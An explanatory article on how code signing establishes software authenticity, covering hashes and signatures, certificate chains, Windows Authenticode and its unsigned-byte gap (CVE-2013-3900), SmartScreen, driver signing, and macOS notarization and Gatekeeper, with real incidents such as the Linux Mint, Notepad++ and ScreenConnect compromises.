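# Code signing and publisher identity as a test of software authenticity

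## What a digital signature on software proves

A digital signature on software is a short piece of data that a publisher computes from a program using a secret key and distributes with the program. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the program has not changed since it was signed and that the signature was made with that secret key.

A downloaded installer's name, icon and version number don't show that it is genuine, because anyone can copy them. In the 1990s, buyers could go by the shop and the box. O'Reilly's *Code Signing and Microsoft’s Authenticode* gives the example of a shrink-wrapped copy of Windows 95 with a hologram that forgers would find hard to imitate. Downloaded software has no box, and Microsoft shipped early versions of Authenticode, its system for signing Windows programs, with the Internet Explorer 3.02 and 4.0 browsers.

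### From a file to a trusted name

The check starts with a digest, a short value of fixed length that a hash function computes from a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit digest whatever the file's size, and changing a single byte of the file gives a different digest. The US standards institute NIST, in its *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), names two properties that a hash function needs. It must be computationally infeasible to find an input that yields a digest chosen in advance, or to find two different inputs with the same digest. But a hash function contains no secret, so an attacker who alters the installer can compute the new digest as easily as the publisher computed the original. A digest therefore identifies a file but does not show where it came from.

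Signing uses a pair of matching keys. The publisher keeps the signing key (also called the private key) secret and can give the public key to everyone. To sign, the publisher puts the installer's digest and the signing key through a signature algorithm, which outputs the signature. The recipient's computer recalculates the digest from the file it received, then puts that digest, the signature and the public key through a verification algorithm, which returns valid or invalid.

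RSA, one of the three signature algorithms that NIST approves, can be illustrated with small numbers. The public key is a modulus *n* and an exponent *e*, and the signing key is *n* and another exponent, *d*. The signature on a digest *h* is *s* = *h*^*d* mod *n*, the remainder after dividing *h*^*d* by *n*. The recipient accepts it if *s*^*e* mod *n* equals *h*. Suppose *n* = 33, *e* = 3, *d* = 7 and *h* = 4. The signature is 4^7 mod 33 = 16, and the check gives 16^3 mod 33 = 4, which matches the digest. If someone alters the file in transit and its digest becomes 5, the check still gives 4, so the computer rejects the file.

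To sign the altered file, the attacker would need *d*, which anyone who knows the two prime factors of *n* can compute. Factoring 33 into 3 and 11 is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the moduli used in practice, which have more than six hundred digits. Real implementations also pad the digest before signing it. Some older guides, including Microsoft's *Introduction to Code Signing*, describe signing as encrypting the digest with the private key. This is only roughly true of RSA, and it does not apply to the elliptic-curve algorithms that NIST also approves, where the recipient checks an equation without decrypting anything.

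So far the recipient has a public key but does not know whose it is. In an extreme example from NIST, a stranger could generate a working key pair, sign a message with it and pass the message off as the US President's, and the signature would still verify.

The recipient still needs a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named person, company or account. A certificate authority (CA), an organisation that checks applicants' identities, issues and signs it. In Microsoft's description, the publisher generates the key pair, sends the CA the public key with evidence of identity, and keeps the signing key. The CA examines the evidence, signs a message containing the name and public key, and returns the message and signature together as the certificate, which the publisher attaches to the program. The recipient's computer checks the CA's signature on the certificate the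 same way it checks the publisher's signature on the installer.

Checking a certificate authority's (CA's) signature on a certificate requires the CA's own public key, which comes in another certificate that a further CA may have signed. The chain ends at the trust root, the set of top-level keys that the recipient's machine accepts without further proof. Cooper, Feldman and Witte (2018), in *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing*, call these keys trust anchors and observe that how far they deserve trust depends on how they were installed, stored and managed. The maker of the operating system usually installs them, but users can add their own. Some users of Notepad++, a free Windows text editor, installed the project's own root certificate. Once the project had a certificate from the commercial CA GlobalSign, Notepad++ (2025) advised them to remove the root certificate. The advice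 is sound, since whoever controls a root key can vouch for any name on a machine that accepts it.

In *Ten Risks of PKI*, a critique of public key infrastructure, Ellison and Schneier (2000) asked who had made certificate authorities (CAs) trusted. They pointed out that in the cryptographic literature, a "trusted" CA is only one that handles its own private keys well.

### Five questions inside "is it authentic?"

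The person with the installer asked one question, but it has several parts, and a file can pass on one and fail on the next:

1. **Bytes.** Are these the bytes that were signed?
2. **Key.** Which key signed them?
3. **Holder.** Who held that key when it signed?
4. **Entitlement.** Is that party entitled to publish this product?
5. **Behaviour.** Does the product behave as its users expect?

If a signature verifies, someone with the signing key signed exactly this digest, and the recipient need not trust the website, the network or the person who passed the file on. This is true only while the algorithms remain secure. The security firm Trail of Bits notes in *Verifying Windows binaries, without Windows* that the makers of the Flame malware exploited a weakness in MD5, an old hash function, to impersonate a Microsoft certificate. A large quantum computer would threaten the algorithms in current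 use, so the US government approved two replacement standards in August 2024, which are described on NIST's *Digital Signatures* page. The signature also covers only the bytes that go into the digest, which may not be the whole file. Microsoft says this is the case with Authenticode, which leaves room in the file for more signatures and timestamps.

Establishing who held the signing key depends on institutions as well as mathematics. NIST uses *verification* for the mathematical check of a signature and *validation* for that check plus assurance about who owns the key. That assurance depends on the certificate authority (CA) having checked the applicant properly and on the publisher having kept the signing key to itself. Cooper and colleagues list theft of the signing key and the issue of unauthorised certificates among the main threats to code signing, and the mathematical check detects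 neither. Trust in a signature also depends on when it was made, so signing systems use revocation (the withdrawal of a certificate before it expires) and trusted timestamps (a third party's signed statement that a signature existed at a given time).

Institutions also help establish whether a signer is entitled to publish a program, though less firmly. A certificate authority confirms that an applicant is the company it claims to be, but not that the company makes the program in question, so the recipient has to know from another source which name to expect. In December 2025, after attackers had hijacked Notepad++'s updates, the UAE Cyber Security Council gave users that name. It told them to make sure that Notepad++ had signed the installer, under a GlobalSign certificate, and to stop if the publisher appeared as "Unknown Publisher".

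Microsoft acknowledges that Authenticode cannot guarantee that signed code is safe to run. It argued that signing makes publishers accountable, because those who put their names to their code have a reason not to ship anything harmful. Under its proposed criteria, applicants for a certificate also had to pledge not to knowingly distribute viruses. This is a sensible deterrent for a company with a reputation to lose but a weak one for a new company. Trail of Bits notes that even an honest publisher's signed software may contain bugs, or load plugins, scripts or libraries that the signature does not cover.

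Treating a signature as evidence of how a program will behave is risky because attackers know that people and machines do this. Kim, Kwon and Dumitras note in *Certified Malware* that signed malware can get past protections that admit only validly signed programs, and that antivirus products often skip signed files.

Suppose now that the downloaded file is MarrowbySetup.exe, the installer for an invented note-taking program from an invented firm, Marrowby Software Ltd.

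| Question | What the recipient finds | What the answer rests on | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes | The file's digest matches the signed one | Mathematics | A download mirror serves an altered copy with the old signature attached |
| Key | The signature verifies with the public key in the attached certificate | Mathematics | An attacker alters the installer and signs it again with another key |
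| Holder | The certificate is in the name of Marrowby Software Ltd and chains to a root on her machine | The CA's identity check and Marrowby's care of its key | A thief signs with Marrowby's stolen key |
| Entitlement | Her paid licence from two years ago bears the same company name | Knowledge from outside the signature | Another company, Marrowby Apps LLC, signs a lookalike under its own genuine certificate |
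| Behaviour | Nothing, from the signature | Testing, reviews, Marrowby's record | Marrowby ships a faulty or hostile update |

If the file had carried no signature, she could not have concluded that it was fake. Certificates cost money and require paperwork. One participant in a discussion at the CA/Browser Forum (2026), the industry body that sets rules for CAs, described independent developers, open-source maintainers and small teams without a formal legal entity as effectively excluded from code signing. A missing signature is a strong warning only when the real publisher is known to sign its software.

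### Why a published digest is weaker

Many projects publish a digest, often called a checksum, next to the download link, and careful users compare it with the digest of the file they received. This detects a damaged download. It also detects a file tampered with on a mirror, as long as the digest comes from a different server that the attacker doesn't control.

This happened to Linux Mint, a popular version of the Linux operating system, on 20 February 2016. Corbet (2016) reported on the Linux news site LWN that the attackers apparently used a flaw in WordPress, which ran the project's website, to point the download page to a backdoored copy of the system. According to gHacks' *Linux Mint hacked, ISO images compromised*, they also changed the checksum on the site so that the backdoored copy would match it when users checked. *Hacked Linux Mint*, from the open-source foundation CNCF, puts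 the downloads in the hundreds and classes the attack as a compromise of the publishing infrastructure but not of the developers' keys.

A signature would have helped because the keys were safe. Commenters on the Linux Mint blog soon pointed out that, with signed releases, the swapped images would have had incorrect signatures even though the attackers had rewritten the checksums. But they also noted that if users fetch the public key through a link on the same website, an attacker can replace that link too.

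The trust root gives a signature its advantage over a published digest. Every release has a new digest, so the recipient has to fetch it each time, from a page that an attacker may have taken over. A public key can stay the same over many releases. The recipient may already have it from an earlier install, or may be able to check it against roots that came with the machine, and a break-in at the download site changes neither the installed key nor the roots. Cooper and colleagues write that without a CA, the public key has to travel by some trusted separate channel. A digest sent that way, such as one the maker reads out over the telephone, would be as good as a signature for that one file, but few people will make that call for every update.

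A lockfile records the exact version and digest of every outside component that a software project uses, and the package manager, the tool that fetches those components, refuses any file that does not match. In *Signing is for the bad days*, the developer Nesbitt (2026) says he is often asked what a signature would add by people who already have a lockfile, encrypted connections and a package registry that hashes its files. He admits that it adds little that anyone can see when nothing has gone wrong. But a pinned digest, he argues, shows only that the bytes have not changed since the developer locked them, not that they were ever the right bytes. If a developer first adds a library after an attacker has replaced it, the lockfile records the attacker's digest, and every later install of the malicious file passes the check.

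Signing makes trust in software depend on the signing key, so it stops helping if the key is kept where an attacker can use it. Nesbitt points out that when a project keeps its one key online so that its build server can sign releases automatically, whoever takes over that server can sign anything. A signature would not by itself have stopped the backdoor in xz, a widely used compression tool, either, because the maintainer who put it into the release archive was responsible for making that archive, and that maintainer's signature would have verified. Nesbitt favours adding a signed record of each build step, so that recipients can check that the archive matches the public source code.

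A signature protects users only if someone checks it. The attackers who broke into Notepad++'s shared hosting server in June 2025 could redirect some users' update requests to their own servers. According to Help Net Security's *Notepad++ secures update channel in wake of supply chain compromise* (2026), the altered installers ran because the updater, before version 8.8.9, did not verify the signature or certificate on the installers it downloaded. Notepad++ says that since that release the updater checks both and aborts if either check fails. The updater needs both checks because an attacker can validly sign a malicious installer with his own key, and only the certificate shows that the key is not the publisher's. Version 8.9.2, released in February 2026, extended the check to the small file that holds the download address.

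## Checking a signed Windows program

The Notepad++ updater now checks an Authenticode signature, the same kind Windows checks when someone runs a downloaded installer. Windows programs and DLLs, the libraries of code that programs share, use a format called Portable Executable (PE). A PE file starts with headers that tell Windows how to load it, followed by sections that hold the code and data. The signature is usually after the sections, in a block at the end of the file called the certificate table.

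### What the signature contains

The headers list the positions and sizes of special parts of the file, and one 8-byte entry points to the certificate table. Trail of Bits notes that this entry gives a position in the file on disk, while every other entry gives an address in memory. Windows does not load the table into the program's memory, so nothing in it runs as part of the program.

The table can hold several signatures, which helps publishers with customers on old versions of Windows that don't trust a newer CA. Each signature begins with 8 bytes that give its length, revision and type. The rest is a SignedData structure, which Microsoft adapted from PKCS#7, a general standard for packaging signed data. According to the overview of Microsoft's 2008 Authenticode specification, quoted in *Best practices for signature verifcation* (Vuorikoski, 2026), the structure holds the file's digest,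 a signature made with the publisher's signing key, and the certificates that tie that key to a legal entity. The publisher can add a description, a web address and a trusted timestamp.

The publisher does not sign the file's digest directly. *Format of a Signed File*, a description from the time when Authenticode used the old MD5 hash function, gives the order of work:

1. The signing tool computes the file's digest, *H*₁, and writes it into a small record.
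2. It computes the digest of that record, *H*₂, and writes it into a list of attributes, next to details about the signer.
3. It computes the digest of the list, *H*₃, and signs *H*₃ with the signing key.

If an attacker changes the program's code, the file's digest no longer equals *H*₁. He can write the new value into the record, but then the record's digest no longer equals *H*₂. If he corrects *H*₂ as well, the list's digest no longer equals *H*₃, and he has no signature on the new digest.

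The publisher cannot include the timestamp in this list of attributes, because she signs the list before the timestamping service timestamps her signature. The timestamp goes into a separate list of *unauthenticated attributes*, which her signature does not cover.

### Which bytes the digest covers

The file's digest leaves out three parts of the file that change when the publisher adds a signature. The first is the certificate table, which contains the signature, and a signature cannot be part of its own input. The second is the 8-byte entry that records the table's location and size. The third is a 4-byte checksum in the headers, an old check for accidental corruption that depends on the whole file.

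Suppose that MarrowbySetup.exe, the invented installer, is a file of exactly 1,000,000 bytes in PE32+, the 64-bit version of the format, and that the certificate table takes up the last 12,000. Suppose also that its main PE header starts at byte 128, counting from zero. The file then divides like this:

| Bytes | Contents | Length | In the digest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 215 | Start of the headers | 216 | Yes |
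| 216 to 219 | Checksum | 4 | No |
| 220 to 295 | More of the headers | 76 | Yes |
| 296 to 303 | Certificate table entry | 8 | No |
| 304 to 987,999 | Rest of the headers, and all the sections | 987,696 | Yes |
| 988,000 to 999,999 | Certificate table | 12,000 | No |

The hashed parts add up to 216 + 76 + 987,696 = 987,988 bytes. The verifier hashes these in order as one continuous sequence, so the remaining 12,012 bytes have no effect on the result.

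Authenticode hashes a program's sections in the order they lie in the file, regardless of their order in the headers, so a verifier can read an ordinary program from start to end. But the steps in Microsoft's 2008 specification give the wrong digest when sections overlap each other or the header, according to *Microsoft Authenticode Signature Verification* from ClamAV, an open-source virus scanner. Two verifiers could therefore disagree about such a file even if both followed the published rules. A signature can also include a separate digest for each page of the program (usually 4,096 bytes). Windows uses these digests for drivers that run in its kernel, the core of the operating system, but Trail of Bits found that the specification doesn't document their layout.

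Almost any useful change to a program changes the hashed bytes. Help Net Security's *BubbleLoader malware turns copies of WinRAR and Windows Media Player into carriers* (2026) describes a tool that makes ordinary Windows programs carry other malware. It rewrites a few instructions at the entry point, where Windows begins running the program, and adds two PNG images, one of them fake and full of encrypted code. The entry point lies in a section, so the edited copy's digest no longer matches the one the publisher signed. ReversingLabs, the security firm that analyzed the tool, recommends verifying signatures to catch such copies. Someone has to run that check, because by default Windows will still start an ordinary program with a broken signature.

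### The verifier's steps

Windows does the work in a function called WinVerifyTrust, which other programs can call. A full check goes as follows:

1. **Digest.** Compute the digest of the file, without the omitted bytes, and compare it with the digest in the signature.
2. **Signature.** Take the public key from the signer's certificate and check the signature on the list of attributes, then check that the list matches the record that holds the file's digest.
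3. **Chain.** Check the signature on each certificate in turn, up to a root that the machine accepts.
4. **Purpose.** Check that the certificate allows code signing. A certificate for a website does not.
5. **Dates.** Check that the certificate was valid at the time of the check or, if there is a trusted timestamp, at the time of signing.
6. **Revocation.** Find out whether the issuer has withdrawn any certificate in the chain.

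The first two steps cover the questions about the bytes and the key, and the other four concern the key's holder. The purpose check can be decisive, as with Flame, whose makers impersonated a Microsoft certificate that Windows accidentally trusted for code signing.

ClamAV shows a real certificate that Symantec issued to Google. It allows code signing, was valid from 16 December 2015 to 16 December 2018, and includes web addresses for checking revocation. Because the certificate has expired, a program signed with it can pass the date check today only if the signature has a trusted timestamp. The revocation check needs an internet connection. ClamAV warns that when Windows can't reach the revocation lists, it may assume that no certificate in the chain has been revoked, so a "valid" result from an offline machine is weaker than one from an online machine.

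### Reading the result

The quickest check on Windows is to right-click the file, choose Properties and open the Digital Signatures tab. The tab lists the signer's name, but the name can appear even when someone has altered the file, so the recipient has to select the signature and click Details to see whether Windows reports it as OK. She can also open the certificate from there.

Developers more often use signtool, which comes with Microsoft's development kit. The command `signtool verify /pa /v MarrowbySetup.exe` checks the installer and prints the chain. Without `/pa`, signtool applies the rules for drivers and may reject a perfectly good application. PowerShell, the Windows command shell, has a command called Get-AuthenticodeSignature, which returns the signer's certificate and a one-word status:

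| Status | What it means for the recipient |
|---|---|
| Valid | The digest, signature and chain pass. She still has to read the name. |
| HashMismatch | The hashed bytes differ from the ones the publisher signed. She should discard the file. |
| NotSigned | Windows found no signature for the file. |
| NotTrusted | This machine does not trust the signer's certificate. |
| UnknownError | Some other check failed. Often the chain ends at a root that the machine doesn't accept, and the accompanying message gives the reason. |

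On Linux, osslsigncode does a similar job. In ClamAV's example, which checks a Google program, the "current" digest comes from the signature and the tool computes the "calculated" digest from the file. The two match, and the next line reads "Signature verification: ok". The tool also prints two checksums, which are not evidence of authenticity. It then lists the certificates, with Symantec as the issuer of Google's and a VeriSign root as the issuer of Symantec's. The root is not in the file, so the verifier must already have it.

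A signature check outside Windows may not verify the certificate chain. Trail of Bits' library for verifying Authenticode signatures on other systems skips this step because the machine may not have the right root certificates. A pass shows that the file matches its signature and that the signature was made with the certificate's key, but it doesn't show who holds the key. The issuer name in the certificate doesn't identify the holder either, because it is only text. A forger can write a certificate that names a real CA as its issuer, sign malware with the matching key, and pass every check before the one that verifies the CA's signature.

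### Signatures in a separate file

A Windows file with no signature inside it may still be signed, because the publisher can put the digests of one or more files into a separate catalogue file, whose name ends in .cat, and sign that. To check a file, Windows computes its digest, looks for that digest in the catalogues on the machine and checks the signature on the catalogue that lists it. Signify's *Supported File Types*, the documentation of a Python library for checking signatures, says that catalogues are most common with drivers and that Windows usually keeps them in the CatRoot folder, which one of its background services indexes.

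Many programs that come with Windows are signed in this way. They have no Digital Signatures tab, and a tool that checks only the file itself will find no signature. A program copied to a machine that lacks its catalogue will also seem unsigned there. So a result of "no signature" means little unless the tool searched the catalogues, as Get-AuthenticodeSignature does on current versions of Windows and signtool does with `/a`.

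Catalogues can also cover files that have no place to store a signature, such as text files. Windows has modules that select which bytes of particular file types go into the digest. Microsoft says that when Windows checks a file against a catalogue, it uses these modules only for PE files and CAB archives, an older Windows packaging format, and hashes all other files in full. A signed catalogue therefore protects every byte of a text file but not every byte of a program.

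### Bytes that can change under a valid signature

Some of the 12,012 bytes outside the digest of MarrowbySetup.exe can change while its signature stays valid. Changing the signature, the signed attributes or the record that holds the file's digest would break it, but the checksum, the padding after the signature and the unauthenticated attributes can change. The certificate table can also grow, because the digest skips the entry that holds its size. A valid signature therefore proves only that nobody has altered the hashed bytes since the company signed the program, although Microsoft (2013) wrote that it proves this of the whole program. Microsoft's current documentation states that someone can add content to a signed PE file without breaking the signature.

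The digest can leave out parts of other file types too. For MSI files, a common kind of Windows installer package, it always covers the contents, according to Signify, but it covers the metadata (the properties of the parts that hold those contents) only if the package has an extra signature section.

Some software companies use the gap to give each customer an installer with that customer's settings already in it. Signing every copy separately takes time and gives more machines access to the signing key, so these companies sign one installer and then write the settings into the table. Microsoft lists three places where they do this: the padding after the signature, the unauthenticated attributes, and an additional signature under a certificate that the company made for itself. It says that each technique brings risk. The added content cannot run by itself, but the signed program may read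 it and trust it because the rest of the file is signed.

Attackers were already exploiting the gap in 2013, and Microsoft responded with an optional stricter check. The gap is CVE-2013-3900 in the public list of known security flaws. If an administrator turns on the check through the Windows registry setting EnableCertPaddingCheck, Windows rejects any signature whose padding contains anything but zeros.

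The check is still optional. Microsoft republished its notice, *WinVerifyTrust Signature Validation Vulnerability* (2022), to tell customers that the setting is available in all supported versions of Windows 10 and 11. According to OpenCVE's copy of the entry, *CVE-2013-3900*, Microsoft does not plan to make the stricter behaviour the default. The reason is probably that a stricter default would break installers that honest companies have already shipped. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 10 January 2022, according to SIRP's *CVE-2013-3900 on CISA KEV*, and an assessment from February 2025 in GCVE's *CVE-2013-3900* still lists exploitation as active.

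Even without the setting, Windows looks for one kind of abuse. Some installers unpack themselves from an archive that the signature does not protect, so an attacker could replace the archive with his own. *Cheating Authenticode, Redux* (Eric, 2016) explains that Windows therefore scans the signature area for the markers of common archive formats, such as ZIP, and treats the signature as invalid if it finds one. Hidden rules like this can also affect honest publishers. Elastic Security Labs' *Investigating a Mysteriously Malformed Authenticode Signature* describes how one of the company's own programs, signed with signtool in its routine build, failed verification as "malformed".

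According to Microsoft, the padding check examines only the padding, so it misses data in the unauthenticated attributes. It also has no effect on a PE file signed through a catalogue, because Windows does not look at that file's embedded signature.

The attributes mattered in a 2025 campaign in which attackers turned signed installers for ScreenConnect, ConnectWise's remote-support tool, into malware. SecurityWeek reported that ConnectWise stored settings in the certificate table to avoid signing the installer again for each customer, and that attackers stored their own settings there. The AAVAR conference abstract *ConnectUnwise* says that these settings included the address of the server the program connects to and the messages it shows, and that the installers reached victims through phishing emails, cloud platforms and AI-related websites. The altered installers gave attackers control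 of the victim's desktop, sometimes behind a fake Windows update screen, and still had a valid ConnectWise signature. Go and Hahn (2025), in a report for the security firm G Data also titled *ConnectUnwise*, date the new wave of abuse to around March 2025. G Data told ConnectWise on 12 June, and by 17 June, according to SecurityWeek, the company had revoked the signature on the samples.

G Data criticised ConnectWise more than Authenticode. It said putting data in the table is common practice, but ConnectWise had let unauthenticated data control the program's appearance and important behaviour. This seems right. If unsigned bytes can only record which advertisement brought in the customer, an attacker gains little by changing them. If they determine who controls the computer, the signature covers the code but not the choice that matters most to the user.

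Attackers used the technique before that campaign and have continued to use it since. Cohen (2022), in *Can You Trust a File's Digital Signature*, described Zloader, banking malware whose makers hid its payload in a signed Windows library. TrendAI found about 205 KB of encrypted data in the unauthenticated attributes of files from SimpleHelp, another remote-support tool. Uzan (2026), writing for the security firm Morphisec in November, reported in *Beyond the Signature* that attackers hide malware in the certificate tables of PE files.

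A recipient can guard against this by comparing the digest of the whole file, including the parts the signature doesn't cover, with one the publisher provides. This checksum is weaker than a signature in most ways, but it catches a change that the signature misses. It can't help when the publisher gives every customer a different copy, and publishers who do that are the most likely to put settings in the table. They would do better to sign the settings separately and have the program check that signature before using them.

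### The publisher prompt and SmartScreen

When an installer asks for administrator rights, Windows shows a prompt. If the signature is valid, the prompt shows the publisher's name from the certificate. Otherwise, it lists the publisher as unknown. Most users see the result of the signature check only in this prompt, and they have to judge for themselves whether the named publisher is entitled to release the software.

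Downloaded files also go through SmartScreen, a reputation check in Windows. According to Microsoft, it considers whether the signing certificate belongs to a known, trusted publisher, and whether other people have downloaded the exact file without signs of malicious behaviour. A new program can trigger a warning even if its publisher has signed it properly. The warning for a signed program labels the app unrecognised but shows the verified publisher's name. If the program is unsigned, or signed with a certificate the publisher made for itself, the user sees "Windows protected your PC" and has to choose "Run anyway" to run it. A company's administrators can remove that choice.

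A program's reputation grows with downloads. Microsoft gives no exact threshold but says building a reputation can take several weeks and hundreds of clean installs. Signing helps most with later versions, since a new file can benefit from the certificate's reputation, while an unsigned program has to start again with every update. Apps from the Microsoft Store, which Microsoft re-signs, never trigger the warning. EV certificates, which CAs issue after stricter identity checks, used to give a program a good reputation from the first download. text/plain's *Best Practices for SmartScreen AppRep* (2024) dates this benefit to roughly 2013 to 2019.

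SmartScreen therefore measures how familiar a program is more than whether it is authentic. A warning on a signed program from a small company is weak evidence against it. The absence of a warning shows that the file or its publisher has a record without known trouble, which is useful but does not rule out an attack that nobody has noticed yet. The check also covers only the main file that the user runs, not the other files that program loads. Smart App Control, a stricter feature on some Windows 11 machines, applies to all executable files, downloaded or not, and blocks unsigned ones unless they have a good reputation.

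### Drivers

Windows is much stricter about drivers that run in its kernel, because a malicious one could take over the whole machine. It requires them to have a signature that traces back to an authority Microsoft trusts, and in 2026 Microsoft narrowed its list of trusted authorities.

Under the cross-signing programme, which began in the early 2000s, outside CAs gave driver makers certificates that the Windows kernel accepted. Writing for Microsoft in *Advancing Windows driver security*, Waxman (2026) says that the CAs checked applicants with varying care and that the programme gave no assurance about the drivers. The makers also had to protect their own signing keys, which led to theft and abuse. Microsoft closed the programme in 2021 and all the certificates have expired, but Windows continued to trust many of the drivers.

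The April 2026 update ended that default trust on recent versions of Windows 11 and on Windows Server 2025. These versions now accept drivers that have passed the Windows Hardware Compatibility Program (WHCP), as well as widely used older drivers on an allow list. Microsoft based the list on two years of data about which drivers users' machines load.

To get a driver through WHCP, its maker registers with an EV certificate, runs Microsoft's compatibility tests and submits the driver with the results. Microsoft scans the driver for malware and, if it passes, signs it with Microsoft's own certificate. Unlike the signature on an ordinary program, this one carries Microsoft's name instead of the maker's and shows that the driver went through Microsoft's tests. According to the 2008 specification that Vuorikoski quotes, an ordinary Authenticode signature does not convey information about quality,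 but a signature from a scheme that signs only software that has passed certain tests can.

According to Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy*, each machine starts in evaluation mode, where Windows records the drivers that the new rule would block but still loads them. Blocking begins only after 100 hours of use and three restarts (two on Windows Server) without such a driver. Each time one loads, the count resets. This avoids breaking old printers and scanners, but a machine that regularly loads an old driver outside the allow list may never start blocking, so attackers could still load an untrusted cross-signed driver there.

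Once blocking begins, an ordinary user cannot exempt individual drivers. Turning off the whole policy requires switching off Secure Boot, the firmware's check on the software that starts the machine, and deleting the policy files by hand. Microsoft made this process manual so that malware with administrator rights cannot turn the policy off. Organisations can allow their own drivers through a separate policy, which they must sign with a key already authorised in the machine's Secure Boot settings.

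## Checking a signed and notarized Mac app

Before a Mac opens a downloaded app for the first time, Gatekeeper, a part of macOS since 2012, checks the developer's signature and looks for evidence that Apple has scanned that exact build for malware. Apple introduced this scan, called notarization, in 2018 and requires it for software distributed outside the App Store. Since macOS Catalina, released in 2019, Macs have by default blocked downloaded apps that Apple has not notarized.

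Apple also issues the certificates, whereas a Windows publisher can choose among several CAs. The Eclectic Light Company's *Why notarize apps?* (2024), a Mac blog article, explains that CAs differ in how careful they are and that Apple wanted to control revocation itself.

### What the developer does

1. **Certificate.** The developer joins Apple's developer programme, which costs 99 US dollars a year, and generates a key pair. Apple issues a Developer ID certificate that ties the public key to her name and a ten-character Team ID.
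2. **Signing.** She signs the app and everything in it with Apple's codesign tool, which adds a trusted timestamp.
3. **Hardened runtime.** While signing, she turns on the hardened runtime, a set of restrictions that macOS enforces while the app runs.
4. **Upload.** She sends the signed app to Apple, which scans it automatically.
5. **Ticket.** If the scan finds nothing, Apple issues a ticket, a signed record that it has notarized this build.
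6. **Stapling.** She attaches ("staples") the ticket to the app so that a Mac can check it without an internet connection.

A Mac app is a folder that looks like one file, so codesign has to cover many files with one signature. It computes a digest of each 4,096-byte page of the main program and stores these digests in a table called the code directory. It also lists the digests of the other files in the folder and adds the digest of that list to the table. The digest of the whole table, the CDHash, identifies the build. As with Authenticode's nested digests, an attacker who replaces even one icon cannot make all the digests match again without changing the CDHash, which breaks the developer's signature.

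Apple's ticket contains the same CDHashes, signed by Apple. A new version of the app has a new CDHash and needs a new ticket.

The hardened runtime limits what can happen after the app starts. An Apple engineer's 2018 talk, quoted in The Eclectic Light Company's *There’s more to notarization than that* (2019), described two of its rules. Every page of executable code in the app's memory must match the signature that shipped with the app, and any library the app loads must come from Apple or share the app's Team ID. Developers can opt out of individual rules, for example to support other companies' plug-ins.

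A notarization ticket doesn't show that the app's signer asked for it. In September 2019 the developer Thomas Clement found that someone else had notarized the latest version of his app. Jeff Johnson, another Mac developer, concluded that anyone with an Apple developer account could notarize any signed app. The Eclectic Light Company's *Notarization* (2021) reports that other developers found tickets for old versions of their software, some of which had no hardened runtime. The developers hadn't noticed because a ticket can exist on Apple's servers without being attached to the app.

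### What Gatekeeper does at first launch

Browsers and mail programs put a quarantine flag, an attribute named com.apple.quarantine, on the files they download. When the user first opens a flagged app, macOS goes through these checks:

1. **Signature.** Do the app's files match the signature, and does the signature lead to a certificate from Apple?
2. **Ticket.** Is there a ticket for this build, either stapled to the app or on Apple's servers?
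3. **Revocation.** Has Apple revoked the developer's certificate, or issued a revocation ticket for this build?
4. **Prompt.** Does the user want to open it? According to Apple's *Review Gatekeeper security technology and runtime protection*, this question is for people who have been tricked into opening a program that they believed to be a document.

A revocation ticket blocks particular files, so Apple can block one build without revoking the developer's certificate. Apple's *Protecting against malware in macOS* states that Macs fetch these tickets in the background, much more often than they fetch updates to XProtect, macOS's built-in antivirus software. Apple can also issue a revocation ticket for software it never notarized.

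XProtect looks for patterns that Apple has extracted from malware, so it can recognise a variant that Apple has not seen. Apple says XProtect scans every app at first launch and again whenever the app changes. But according to an October 2025 summary in *Notarization*, an index of articles on The Eclectic Light Company's blog, macOS Tahoe skips these scans for notarized apps with a quarantine flag. If so, Apple's scan before release is the only malware scan such an app gets before it runs.

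A user can override Gatekeeper by opening Privacy & Security in System Settings and clicking "Open Anyway", unless an administrator has removed the option. On macOS Sonoma and earlier, users only need to right-click the app and choose Open. A program that is already running can also bypass the check by removing the quarantine flag from a file it has downloaded.

### Reading codesign and spctl

Two Terminal commands, each followed by the app's path, show the same evidence in more detail. `codesign -dv --verbose=4` prints the contents of the signature, and `spctl --assess --verbose=4 --type execute` checks whether Gatekeeper's policy would accept the app. The first command only displays the signature, so the recipient has to run `codesign --verify --deep --strict` on the app to check its files against the signature.

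In *Malware warnings on properly notarized apps*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, the maker of an app called Form posted the output for a build from November 2025. These are the lines that matter most:

| Output | What it means |
|---|---|
| `Identifier=co.Form.desktop` | The developer's own name for the app, which is not proof of who made it |
| `flags=0x10000(runtime)` | The hardened runtime is on |
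| `hashes=13+7` | The code directory holds 13 page digests and 7 digests of other items, including the file list |
| `CDHash=cedcaef9…` | The digest that identifies this build |
| `Authority=` (three lines) | The certificate chain: the developer's certificate, Apple's Developer ID authority and Apple's root |
| `Timestamp=Nov 14, 2025…` | The trusted timestamp |
| `Notarization Ticket=stapled` | The ticket is attached to the app |
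| `TeamIdentifier=92D98F49FU` | The developer's Team ID |
| `Sealed Resources … files=35090` | The number of other files on the signed list |
| `accepted` (spctl) | Gatekeeper's policy allows the app |
| `source=Notarized Developer ID` (spctl) | The reason: a Developer ID signature and a ticket |

The main program is thirteen pages, or at most 53,248 bytes, so nearly all of the app is in the other 35,090 files. If the signature covered only the main program, it would protect very little of the app.

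The Authority lines and the Team ID are the details to compare with what the recipient knows about the publisher. An ad hoc signature has neither, and a computer can make one without any certificate. Macs with Apple processors won't run unsigned code, so developers' tools now add an ad hoc signature automatically. A recipient who knows only that a Mac app is signed therefore knows almost nothing about who published it until they see the certificate.

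The app Form passed all these tests, yet users who downloaded it still saw a warning that Apple could not verify that it was free of malware. An Apple engineer replied that the most common cause by far is library validation, which restricts the libraries an app may load. Some developer tools may turn this rule off by default, which can trigger a Gatekeeper warning. So a warning can appear on an authentic app even when spctl accepts it.

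### What the scan looks for

Apple says that it scans apps for known malware and issues a notarization ticket if it finds none. It does not claim to confirm that an app does what its description promises, or that a developer has the right to use a product's name. The scan also cannot examine code that the app downloads later. According to an April 2026 summary in the Eclectic Light Company's index, fraudulent apps are commonly notarized, and some have come from the App Store.

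In August 2020, a Twitter user, Peter Dantini, noticed fake Flash Player updates on homebrew.sh, a site that borrowed the name of the software installer Homebrew. *Apple Approved Malware* (Wardle, 2020) showed that Apple had notarized them. They contained Shlayer, which the security firm Kaspersky had called the most prevalent Mac malware. The app hid encrypted data in a picture file, starting at byte 1,381. When the app ran, a short command decrypted the data and started the resulting program, adware called Bundlore. Although Shlayer was well known, Apple's scan evidently did not recognise it in this form.

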